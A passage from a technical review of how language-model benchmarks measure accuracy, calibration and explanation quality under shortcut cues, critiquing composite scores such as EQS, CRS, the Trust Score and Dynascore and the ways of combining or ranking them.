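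HELM no longer tracks new models. It entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's project documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Stanford doesn't plan to add evaluations to the official leaderboards, according to the wiki article *HELM Benchmark*.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* shows how a suite can report calibration without token probabilities. Scale and the Center for AI Safety built this set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and the prompt asks each model for an answer and its confidence. Another language model, o3-mini, checks the answer against the correct one. The leaderboard gives accuracy and a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

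RMS calibration error = √( Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² )

RMS error resembles ECE but squares the difference in each bin, so large errors count for more. In the earlier two-bin example, where ECE was 0.070, the RMS error is 0.074. With the same bins, RMS error is never lower than ECE, so the two shouldn't be compared directly.

The table gives the leaderboard's values for six models, in percent. The models' names come from two versions of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column, which isn't on the leaderboard, shows roughly what the error would be if a model with the same accuracy had always stated 100% confidence.

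| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error at constant 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |

Gemini's stated confidence was hardly more informative than a constant 100%. GPT-5.4 Pro had a much lower calibration error, although the two models' accuracies are too close for Scale's ranking rule to separate them. The contrast with Gemini is even greater for the model just above it on the leaderboard, which had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of only 20. Scale's ranks don't reflect this difference because they are based on accuracy alone.

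Calibration errors on the leaderboard have fallen since the benchmark's release, when accuracy was below 10% and the errors were above 80. Some of that fall comes from higher accuracy rather than better judgement of confidence. A model that always states 90% confidence would cut its error from 80 to 40 only by raising its accuracy from 10% to 50%. The model in first place has an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39, which it could have reached by stating about 94% confidence on every question.

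The benchmark also makes models look more overconfident than they would be on ordinary questions. Its developers accepted a question only if several leading models of the time failed it, or did no better than chance if it was multiple-choice. Selecting items that a model gets wrong lowers its accuracy at every level of confidence. A shortcut test that keeps only items that some model failed has the same problem, so its developers should test calibration on models they didn't use to select the items.

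Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is then scored as wrong and overconfident. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* (February 2026 version) cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's team partially replicated that finding. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of its corrected set, HLE-Rolling, that replaced some easy questions with harder ones.

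### Scoring the intermediate steps

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a suite that checks how a model reached its answer, which neither HELM nor Humanity's Last Exam does. In its tasks, the model first recognises concepts in an image, such as a red light or a pedestrian, and then a rule turns the concepts into a label, such as "stop".

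A "reasoning shortcut" in this sense gets the right label from the wrong concepts, and it need not involve a cue unrelated to the task. A driving model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop for both, so label accuracy can't reveal the confusion. If the same model drove an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it could kill a pedestrian it mistook for a red light.

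Since the right concepts are known, rsbench can score them directly. Besides F1 scores for labels and concepts, it reports concept collapse:

collapse = 1 − p / m

Here m is the number of possible concepts (or combinations of concepts) and p is the number the model ever predicts. A model that classifies handwritten digits but outputs only four of the ten has a collapse of 0.6. The table gives some results for adding two digits and for recognising logical patterns in pictures of shapes.

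| Task and model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Adding digits, concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Patterns, CLIP | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Patterns, concept bottleneck model | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

DeepProbLog, which reads the digits with a neural network and adds them with an explicit rule, got nearly all the sums right while misreading almost every digit. This was possible because the training pairs covered only some combinations of digits. If the training label says only that two digits add up to 5, for example, a model can read a 2 and a 3 as a 1 and a 4. CLIP used every concept but often the wrong ones, so low collapse doesn't guarantee that a model uses concepts correctly.

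The suite can also count the possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model. Suppose the label is 1 only if three bits are all 1. A model can arrange the bits in any of six orders without changing the label, so even a complete training set allows six solutions, including the intended one. If the label instead depends on whether the number of 1s is odd, a model can also flip any two bits without changing the label. It can flip no bits or any of three pairs, which gives four choices for each of the six orders, or 24 solutions. With a single training example, the count rises to 192. A tester can use these counts to check whether more data or a different rule would remove the ambiguity.

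Bortolotti and colleagues also tested driving models under changed rules that let the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Labels, normal rules | Concepts | Labels, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
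| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

All five models did worse under the new rules, and label scores under the normal rules gave little indication of how sharply the ordinary network's score would fall. But concept scores didn't predict which models would do well under the new rules. The concept bottleneck model had the highest concept score and the lowest label score under those rules, while CLIP had the lowest concept score and the highest label score. The models differ in many other ways, and for the last two the researchers had to extract the concepts with TCAV, which adds noise. Concept scores are therefore better for finding out what a particular model has confused than for ranking different types of model by robustness.

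The method's main drawback is the amount of annotation it requires. BDD-OIA, the suite's set of real dashcam images, has 4,572 test images and 21 concepts, so scoring every concept takes about 96,000 labels. For most of the other tasks, a program generates the images from known concepts, so nobody has to label them by hand, but the images are less realistic. The method also needs a task with a rule that someone can write down, so it would be hard to apply to a question such as whether an image is persuasive.

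### Medical images

Shortcut benchmarks for medical images have to work without such a rule. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for visual shortcuts in models that write radiology reports. They object that current evaluations score whole reports, for instance by counting the words shared with a reference report. Routine reports contain many standard phrases about normal findings, so a model could score fairly well by repeating "no pleural effusion" and "heart size normal" without using the scan.

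*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tests whether a model's answer changes when the region of the X-ray that matters for the answer is covered. It also covers an irrelevant region for comparison, since any dark patch might disturb a model. The audit found that text-only models could match the accuracy of models that also received the image, so accuracy alone couldn't establish that a model had used the scan.

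Training can improve accuracy while making a model rely less on the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes models trained with rewards for correct final answers. The most accurate, at 58.8%, had the lowest scores on two measures of how much its answers depended on the image. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, a model trained only on text did worse with the correct image, a sign that it was answering from the text.

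Both designs measure accuracy and test whether the model uses the image. With little extra work, a tester could also record the model's confidence and check whether it falls when the image no longer shows the finding. If the answer and confidence both stay the same, a doctor has no warning that the answer may be wrong.

### What limits the choice

The table compares the suites on the three kinds of score.

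| Suite | Accuracy | Confidence | Explanations or steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Split by whether the cue gives the right answer | None | None |
| Shortcut Suite | Split in this way for three of seven sets | Stated confidence, without a calibration error | Similarity and contradiction scores |
| HELM (2022) | Average, plus altered inputs | ECE and selective accuracy | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Average | RMS calibration error | None |
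| rsbench | F1 for labels | None in the main results | F1 for concepts, and collapse |

No suite in the table combines accuracy split by cue, a calibration error and a test of how the model reached its answer. Five practical constraints help explain why.

**Access to probabilities.** HELM Lite dropped calibration for lack of access to models' probabilities. A suite can use models' stated confidence instead, but if it switches between the two, it can't compare its old calibration figures with its new ones.

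Tests built from templates or planted cues come with labels for the cue. For naturally occurring cues, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, someone has to label each image or write a reliable detector. Without these labels, a tester can report average accuracy and ECE, but not worst-group accuracy or the signed gap for each group.

The right explanation is known in rsbench because a rule determines the label from the concepts, and in a hint test because the tester planted the hint. In other tests, a tester can measure whether an explanation is plausible but will struggle to measure whether it is faithful.

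**The cost of grading.** Having three people grade one explanation for each of the 21,000 items in Shortcut Suite would cost about $12,600 for one model and one prompt, at the rates Lee and colleagues estimated. An automatic judge would cost about $360. Having people grade a random 200 explanations from each of the suite's ten groups of items would cost $1,200, with a margin of at most ±7 points for each group. The rates come from a different task, so these costs are only a rough guide.

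Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, which gives a margin of error of about ±2 points on overall accuracy. Only 14% of the questions, about 350, need a picture, and for a model with 46% accuracy, the margin on those is about ±5 points. HELM limits each task to 1,000 items to save money. Someone testing for shortcuts under a similar limit should keep all the rare cue-conflicting items and remove only common ones, then reweight the results to estimate average accuracy.

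### Matching the measures to the purpose

Few testers can afford every measure, and few need them all. The table suggests which to choose first.

| Purpose | Main measures | Useful additions | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model that will answer everything | Average accuracy and Brier score | Worst-group accuracy | Items in the same mix as the intended use |
| Choosing a model whose uncertain answers go to a person | Selective accuracy at the share it will answer alone | Signed gap on cue-conflicting items | A confidence value for every answer |
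| Comparing training methods | Worst-group accuracy, with the average | Signed gap before and after training | A baseline from the same experiment |
| Diagnosing a failure | How often answers change when the cue is added or removed | Concept scores or acknowledgement rate | Pairs of items that differ only in the cue |
| Approving a use | Accuracy and signed gap for each group, with margins | Human review of sampled explanations | Pass marks set in advance, and enough items |

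For choosing a model, a suite's mix of items matters more than its size. In HELM Capabilities, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest mean score, but other models came first on four of the five tasks. For a buyer who needs only one of those tasks, the score on that task is more useful than the mean.

Diagnosis needs different evidence because the aim is to find a cause. Ten pairs of items in which adding a phrase reverses the model's answer can be more informative than a precise average over thousands of unrelated items. Calibration figures add little unless the model's confidence also changes when the phrase is added.

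Approving a model takes the most items, because the tester has to rule out poor performance in every important group. Suppose the pass mark is 90% accuracy on cue-conflicting items and the model's true accuracy is 95%. The tester needs about 240 such items for an 80% chance of showing that the model is above the mark, using the usual 95% confidence interval. With only 50 items, the test would probably fail to show this. If people will rely on the model's explanations, the tester should also run a hint test, because human review can't establish that the explanations are faithful.

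## Combining the scores into one number

A tester who has measured accuracy, calibration and explanations may still want a single number, either to rank models or to decide whether one is good enough to use. The usual choice is a weighted average. With measures x₁ to xₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1, the composite score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

### What a weighted average assumes

A weighted average makes sense only if the measures share a scale, and expressing them all as numbers from 0 to 1 doesn't achieve this. On HANS, a model gets an accuracy of 0.5 by guessing, while a 1 − ECE of 0.5 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 50 percentage points on average.

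The weights also determine how much improvement in one score offsets a loss in another. With equal weights, a model that gives ten more wrong answers per hundred can make up for them by lowering its ECE by 0.10. If the model is overconfident on every kind of item, temperature scaling can lower its ECE that much without correcting any answers.

An average also lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, however low. That may be acceptable in a general ranking, but a hospital shouldn't accept a model that is usually wrong about scans from new scanners just because its explanation score is high.

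Statisticians have argued about these problems in country rankings for decades. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a dispute between those who believe a summary number can capture something real and attract attention and those who would stop at a set of separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook doesn't settle the dispute, but it warns that a composite can disguise serious failings in some dimensions if its construction isn't transparent.

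Much of its advice applies directly to scores for models. Before averaging, a tester has to normalise the measures, and two common ways to do so are

z-score = (x − mean) / standard deviation

min–max = (x − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Both formulas depend on which models are in the comparison, so a model's score can change when another is added. The handbook warns that extreme values can become unintended benchmarks. Both formulas are also linear, so improvements of the same size count equally, whatever the starting point. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, the handbook's running example, uses logarithms for telephones and electricity so that further gains count for less in countries that already have plenty.

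The handbook covers several ways to set weights. Principal component analysis derives them from how the indicators vary together, but this doesn't show how much each one matters. Experts or the public can be asked how important each indicator is, but they need to understand the trade-offs between them. Correlated measures need care because combining them can count the same quality twice. A composite of accuracy and the Brier score would do this, since the Brier score already depends on accuracy.

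Finally, the handbook recommends a sensitivity analysis. The tester changes the set of indicators, the normalisation, the weights and the aggregation method, and checks whether the conclusions still hold.

### A sensitivity analysis of the invented models

Suppose graders gave model A's explanations a score of 0.60 and model B's a score of 0.70. On the original mix of 900 cue-aligned and 100 cue-conflicting items, A has an accuracy of 0.90 and an ECE of zero, and B has an accuracy of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.10. The table shows how the composite changes with the tester's choices.

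| Composite | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of accuracy, 1 − ECE and explanation score | 0.833 | 0.817 |
| Geometric mean of the same three | 0.814 | 0.812 |
| Average, with half the weight on explanations | 0.775 | 0.788 |
| Average, with 1 − Brier score instead of 1 − ECE | 0.803 | 0.804 |
| Average, after temperature scaling | 0.833 | 0.850 |
| Average, with accuracy and ECE from cue-conflicting items only | 0.353 | 0.817 |

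The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores. It penalises uneven results, and a zero on any measure makes the combined score zero. Here it narrows A's lead but doesn't reverse it. The lead disappears if explanations get more than 43% of the weight and the other two measures split the rest equally. It would also disappear if the graders had given A's explanations 0.55 instead of 0.60, and a change of rubric could easily produce that difference.

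The choice of items matters far more than the formula. On cue-conflicting items, A's accuracy is 0.18 and its ECE is 0.72, so B is ahead on all three measures and ranks first under any set of positive weights. If the tester averages each measure over all items, no choice of weights can recover this difference.

### The Explanation Quality Score

Shortcut Suite contains a composite of its own. The Explanation Quality Score (EQS) that Yuan and colleagues report is the average of their similarity score, SFS, and their contradiction score, ICS:

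EQS = 0.5 × SFS + 0.5 × ICS

The ICS affects the ranking much more than the SFS does, even though they have equal weights, because it varies more. Over all models and sets, the SFS ranges from 83.2 to 93.3, a span of about 10 points, and the ICS from 4.1 to 69.2, a span of about 65. Since the SFS is always near 90, the EQS is roughly 45 plus half the ICS, so a model that contradicted itself in every explanation would still score about 45.

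The table gives the results on the Standard set with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts. The last column shows the ranking if both scores are converted to z-scores before averaging, which does give them equal influence. This column isn't in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy | SFS | ICS | EQS | Rank by EQS | Rank with z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69.6 | 88.5 | 45.5 | 67.0 | 1 | 6 |
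| Gemini-Pro | 72.7 | 89.2 | 43.0 | 66.1 | 2 | 5 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 56.3 | 90.2 | 41.5 | 65.9 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 34.7 | 62.9 | 4 | 2 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 60.3 | 90.4 | 33.9 | 62.2 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.7 | 92.1 | 29.0 | 60.6 | 6 | 1 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 48.9 | 90.3 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 7 | 7 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 48.0 | 88.7 | 20.3 | 54.5 | 8 | 8 |

The EQS puts the eight models in the same order as the ICS alone. Mistral-7B comes first although it has the lowest SFS. Combining z-scores instead drops it to sixth and raises GPT-3.5-Turbo from sixth to first. This ranking is no better, because z-scores magnify SFS differences of a point or two that are probably meaningless. Testers should leave out a measure that barely separates good explanations from bad ones, because no weight will make it useful.

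Yuan and colleagues write that more accurate models typically also give better explanations. On the Standard set, the rank correlation between accuracy and EQS is 0.69, but with only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.94. The data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one.

Within GPT-4's own results, the relationship is reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.45 between accuracy and EQS across the ten groups of items, although ten groups are also too few for a firm conclusion. Its EQS is highest on Negation (72.9) and lowest on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap (51.3). This pattern comes from the ICS.

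The published results also contain three errors:

- The EQS of LLaMA2-Chat-70B on the entailment half of the Subsequence set appears as 126.8, on a scale that ends at 100. This is the sum of the two component scores, 90.1 and 36.7, and the correct average is 63.4.
- The four ICS values that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-Pro share on the Subsequence and Constituent sets carry over into the EQS, so at least one model's EQS is probably wrong on all four.
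- The text says that LLaMA2-Chat-70B had an ICS of 41.5 on the Standard set and 13.5 on Negation. The table gives those values to LLaMA2-Chat-13B.

The other 79 EQS values are correct averages of the component scores printed above them. All three errors are also in the preprint that Yuan and colleagues posted in October 2024. If a reader averaged each model's ten EQS values, the first error would raise LLaMA2-Chat-70B's average from 60.6 to 66.9 and move it from fourth place to second.

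### The Composite Reliability Score

Newer composites have similar problems, and some attach a recommendation to the result. Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose a Composite Reliability Score (CRS) for open language models. It is the equally weighted average of three components:

C = max(0, 1 − ECE / ECEₘₐₓ)

R = 1 − (average loss of accuracy on altered questions / accuracy on the original questions)

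U = (AUROC − 0.5) / 0.5

C measures calibration, and ECEₘₐₓ is the highest uncorrected ECE among the models compared. R measures robustness to typos, paraphrases and substituted words. U measures how well the model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. According to the paper, a model with a CRS of at least 0.8 is suitable for deployment with minimal supervision. One between 0.6 and 0.8 needs human oversight, and one below 0.6 is unsuitable where safety is critical. Of ten models tested on five question-answering datasets, only Mistral-8x22B reached the top tier, with a CRS of 0.81.

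The CRS doesn't include accuracy itself. A model that guesses among four options and always gives 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated on average, and typos don't make its guesses any worse, so C and R are both 1. Its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so U is 0. Its CRS is 0.67, which would qualify it for use with human oversight.

C also depends on the worst model in the comparison. The ten models had ECEs in a narrow range, from 0.031 to 0.062, yet Falcon-7B gets zero for calibration because its ECE is the highest. The formula gives Mistral-8x22B a score of 0.50. If the researchers had added an eleventh model with an ECE of 0.30, Mistral-8x22B would get 0.90 with the same ECE. The OECD handbook warns about this kind of unintended benchmark.

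Some of the published numbers don't follow from the formulas. Mistral-8x22B has a printed C of 0.91, but its original ECE gives 0.50, and its best ECE after correction, 0.025, gives 0.60. With 0.60 in place of 0.91, its CRS would be 0.70, and no model would be in the top tier. The totals for the bottom three models are also too high for equal weights:

| Model | Printed CRS | Average of the printed components |
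|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Correcting the average moves Mistral-7B from the middle tier to the lowest.

Salla and colleagues tested other weights, including a set that gave half the weight to calibration and another that gave half to robustness. They report that the top and bottom three models kept their order, but this is weak support for their chosen weights. Mistral-8x22B has the highest printed value on every component, and the bottom three models come last on every component in the same order, so no positive weights could have moved any of these four. The tiers are less stable than the order. With half the weight on robustness, the printed components give Mistral-8x22B a score of 0.79, just below the cutoff for minimal supervision.

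The paper acknowledges that its normalisation and weights are heuristic, and it offers no evidence for the 0.8 threshold. To justify a threshold, researchers would need to know how often models above and below it fail when people supervise them only lightly. Someone would also have to decide how many failures are acceptable for each use. A threshold that is reasonable for general-knowledge questions could be unsafe for medical ones, and the models' five datasets included two general-knowledge sets and one medical set.

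### The Trust Score

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) combines two properties of explanations that rank input features by importance into a Trust Score, 0.5R + 0.5F. Robustness, R, is how little an explanation changes when the researchers add small random noise to the input. Fidelity, F, is meant to show whether the top-ranked features drive the prediction. The case study uses models that predict the severity of malnutrition in Madagascar from 253 records.

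To calculate fidelity, the researchers replace the top k features with their average values and compare the model's outputs f before and after:

Fₖ = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k features replaced)| / |f(x)|

They repeat this for several values of k and average the results. They interpret a value near 1 as a sign that the features matter to the model. But the formula gives 1 when replacing the features changes nothing, so it penalises explanations that identify the features the model relies on. A method that always highlighted the same irrelevant features would get a perfect Trust Score, because neither its explanations nor the predictions would change.

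The error affects the study's ranking of six combinations, formed by applying two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, to three original models. SHAP divides a prediction among the features with a formula from game theory. Replacing F with 1 − F, which matches the paper's interpretation, moves LIME on the neural network from second place to last, and SHAP on XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, from third to first.

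Even that result would be a poor reason to trust SHAP on XGBoost. For some inputs, SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero, so the researchers had to add a tiny constant to calculate robustness. An all-zero explanation can be very stable, and SHAP on XGBoost had the highest robustness of the six, at 0.978. XGBoost's fidelity was also about 0.62 whether the researchers replaced three features or 82 of the 83, so it gave no information about the ranking of the features. A reader who saw only the combined score would miss both problems.

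Ralinirina and colleagues say that choosing the weights takes expert judgement and that no setting is correct for every use. They suggest putting more weight on stability when explaining results to non-technical staff, and more on fidelity for regulators. The suggestions are reasonable, but they didn't test whether people make better decisions with explanations that have higher Trust Scores.

### Estimating an exchange rate from existing models

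Instead of choosing an exchange rate, a tester can try to estimate it. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, did this for a leaderboard that measures performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. They borrow the marginal rate of substitution from economics, which is how much of one good a person would give up to get one more unit of another. They sort the models by performance and calculate, for each neighbouring pair,

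rate = |difference in measure M / difference in performance|

The average of these rates converts M into points of performance. The composite, called the Dynascore, is then a weighted sum:

Dynascore = Σ (weight of M) × M / (average rate for M)

If models use an average of 0.5 GB more memory for every extra point of accuracy, each gigabyte saved counts as two points of accuracy. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other measures share the rest equally, but users can change the weights and see the new ranking immediately.

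Ma and colleagues preferred this method to z-scores because outliers distort z-scores. On the NLI task, z-scores ranked T5, a language model with an F1 score of 67, below a baseline that gives every pair the same label and has an F1 of 32. T5 used so much memory that its memory score alone outweighed its higher F1.

The estimated rates can be just as fragile. T5 and ALBERT had almost the same F1 on NLI (67.16 and 67.29), but T5 used 8.4 GB more memory, so this pair implies a rate of about 65 GB per point. The average over all pairs is about 12 GB per point with T5 on the leaderboard and about 1 GB without it, so removing T5 would make memory count more than ten times as much. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Dynascores change as models join, and they present the rates only as a starting point.

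The rates also describe how existing models happen to differ rather than what users want, and a user may value memory quite differently. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, it gives an exchange rate even when one model is better on both measures and there is no trade-off.

The sentiment results show why shortcut tests in particular should be careful with such a composite. The baseline that always gives the same label had a Dynascore of 57.94, above the 57.39 of FastText, a simple text classifier, even though the baseline's F1 was only 35.93 and FastText's was 53.32. The baseline scored 100 on both fairness and robustness because those scores measure how often a prediction stays the same after the input changes, and its prediction never changes. It would also be unaffected by any cue a tester planted, so a shortcut test should count stability in a model's favor only if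 the model can do the task.

### Combining ranks

A tester can avoid the problem of scales by using only the order of the models on each measure, as the mean win rate in HELM Lite does. But tiny differences in scores can then decide the ranking, and so can the choice of models to compare. HELM Capabilities abandoned the mean win rate for these reasons.

The invented example shows how the choice of models matters. A beats B on two of the three scores, accuracy and ECE, and loses on explanations. Suppose we add two models that are worse than both A and B on accuracy and ECE, with explanation scores between 0.60 and 0.70.

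| Models in the comparison | Win rate of A | Win rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| A, B and two others | 6 of 9 (67%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. A developer could exploit this by submitting extra models with suitable weaknesses.

Comparing models in pairs and choosing the one that scores better on most measures avoids that dependence, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose three models rank, from best to worst, X, Y, Z on accuracy; Y, Z, X on calibration; and Z, X, Y on explanations. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two measures, so no model wins overall.

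No rule for combining rankings can remove the difficulty completely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, every such rule has at least one of these faults: it sometimes fails to produce a consistent order, it can overrule a unanimous preference, it lets other options affect the order of a pair, or it copies one of the rankings. In 2024, Zhang and Hardt applied similar reasoning to benchmarks with many tasks and argued that the more the tasks differ in how they rank the models, the more sensitive the overall ranking becomes to irrelevant changes. Accuracy, calibration and explanation scores often rank models differently, so a ranking built from them is likely to be unstable.

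Arrow's result doesn't apply to an average of scores on a fixed scale, because the average uses the size of each difference as well as the order. But averaging again requires a common scale and a decision about how much gain in one score offsets a given loss in another.

### Minimum standards and Pareto comparison

A tester who doesn't want a good result on one measure to make up for a poor result on another can set a threshold for each. For example, a model might need at least 80% accuracy on cue-conflicting items, confidence no more than 15 points above its accuracy on them, and an explanation score of at least 0.65. B meets all three thresholds, while A meets none.

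Minimum standards suit decisions about whether to use a model, because they guarantee that no important weakness goes unnoticed. But they make sense only if each cut-off marks a meaningful difference, and a model that narrowly misses one still fails. A limit of 9 points on overconfidence instead of 15 would have excluded B. A good model is also less likely to pass when there are several standards. If it has an 80% chance of showing that it meets each of three standards, and the results are independent, it has a 51% chance of showing that it meets all three. Testers should allow for this when choosing the number of items.

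Pareto comparison needs neither weights nor cut-offs. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On the original mix, neither model dominates, because A has better accuracy and ECE while B has better explanation scores. On cue-conflicting items, B dominates A. Dominance is a much stronger result than a lead in a composite score, because it holds for everyone who values all the measures, whatever their priorities.

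But Pareto comparison often can't rank two models. Suppose two models are equally likely to lead on each of k independent measures. The chance that one of them leads on all k is 2^(1−k), which is 25% with three measures and about 6% with five. Adding measures therefore makes a ranking less likely, even if the new measures are nearly irrelevant. A trivial lead on one measure can also keep a model from ranking below another that is much better on the rest, so testers should ignore differences smaller than the margin of error.

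### Scoring each item

Averaging separate scores also hides how often a right answer comes with a good explanation. Suppose two models each answer 80% of items correctly and give good explanations for 80% of items. The first may give good explanations for exactly the items it answers correctly, so it gets both right on 80% of items. The second may give all its bad explanations on items it answers correctly, so it gets both right on only 60%. In general, if a is the share of right answers and e is the share of good explanations, the share of items with both lies between max(0, a + e − 1) and min(a, e).

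Item-level scoring measures the share of items with both a correct answer and a correct explanation. If A's and B's explanation scores were pass rates, A's item-level score could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60, and B's from 0.55 to 0.70. B would probably score higher, but confirming that would require the results for individual items.

In *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, Zhang and Nguyen scored 21 models this way on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and on 500 multiple-choice questions about Amazon's cloud services. The models had to justify the option they chose and explain why the others were wrong. A language model compared each explanation with a reference, and they took the majority of three such judgements.

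Every model's combined score was lower than its answer score, by 10 to 26 points on GPQA and 9 to 45 points on the cloud questions. The ranking also changed. Llama 3.3 70B and the first version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 had similar answer scores on GPQA, but Llama lost 26 points and Claude lost 14. Sometimes a model derived a result that wasn't among the options and picked the closest one.

Not all of the drop reflects bad reasoning, because an explanation could fail for not properly ruling out every other option, even if its case for the right one was sound. Adding five worked examples with reasoning to the prompt reduced the drop on GPQA from 26 to 20 points for Llama 3.3 70B but increased it from 14 to 20 for Mistral Small. A Claude model was the judge on both sets, and Claude models had the smallest drops on both, so bias towards its own family may have contributed. Such bias can't explain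 all the results, since Claude Haiku 3.5 had the second-largest drop on GPQA.

Item-level scoring is useful in a shortcut test mainly because a lucky or copied answer with poor reasoning earns nothing. The main risk is giving full credit to a sound but unfaithful explanation, such as a correct derivation of an answer the model took from a hint. If the tester planted the cue, a better rule would also withhold credit when removing the cue changes the answer.

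### Penalties for wrong answers

Accuracy and confidence can be combined without an arbitrary weight if the tester knows how costly a mistake is. The tester sets a confidence target t and tells the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

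p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a well-calibrated model does best by following the instruction. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed putting such targets in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks, because scoring on accuracy alone rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty.

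The table gives the average score per item for the three invented models with a target of 75%. Models A and B answer every item because their confidence is always above the target. Model C answers only the cue-aligned items, because its confidence is 98% on those and 18% on the cue-conflicting ones.

| Items | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 cue-aligned, 100 cue-conflicting | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
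| 500 of each | −0.68 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Cue-conflicting only | −2.28 | 0.40 | 0 |

C relies on the cue as much as A does, but it avoids nearly all of the harm on cue-conflicting items by declining to answer. Only B is useful on those items. The overall result, like the Brier score, depends on the mix of items.

In this score, a target of 75% means that one wrong answer does as much harm as three right answers do good, a judgment users can agree or disagree with. The score depends only on whether the model's confidence clears the target, so 76% and 99% count the same. Repeating the test with several targets would show where a model's confidence stops being useful. The score also leaves out explanations, and nobody has an equally natural unit for the harm a bad explanation does.

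## Checking a score against human judgement

A score is useful, alone or in a composite, only if it measures the quality it is named after. In a review, Lituiev (2025), an independent researcher, found no evidence that Shortcut Suite's explanation scores do this. Yuan and colleagues give no examples showing that low-scoring explanations are bad, and they do not report how their scores correlate with human ratings. Lituiev therefore rates their conclusion about explanation quality as only partly supported.

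The conclusion seems to depend only partly on the explanation scores. The claim that explanations are generally worse on the shortcut sets depends on them, but Yuan and colleagues identified three types of error by analysing the models' responses, which doesn't require the scores. Lituiev accepts the separate finding that the models were overconfident, though he asks for calibration curves. That finding doesn't need human ratings, because it compares the models' confidence with whether their answers were right.

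### Construct validity

Explanation quality is a construct, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is the evidence that a score measures its construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes seven kinds of this evidence and stresses that validity is always a matter of degree. The table applies them to Shortcut Suite's contradiction score, the ICS.

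| Kind of validity | Question | The ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | GPT-4's 11.3% on a group of items it got entirely right does not |
| Content | Does the score cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It misses contradictions that take three steps to appear |
| Convergent | Does it agree with validated measures of the same construct? | Yuan and colleagues report no comparison |
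| Discriminant | Is it free of other qualities? | It probably depends on the length of the explanation |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that didn't go into it? | A tester could check whether it predicts how often readers notice a wrong answer |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded claims about the construct? | Explanations with planted contradictions should score lower |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | Developers could raise it by making models write less |

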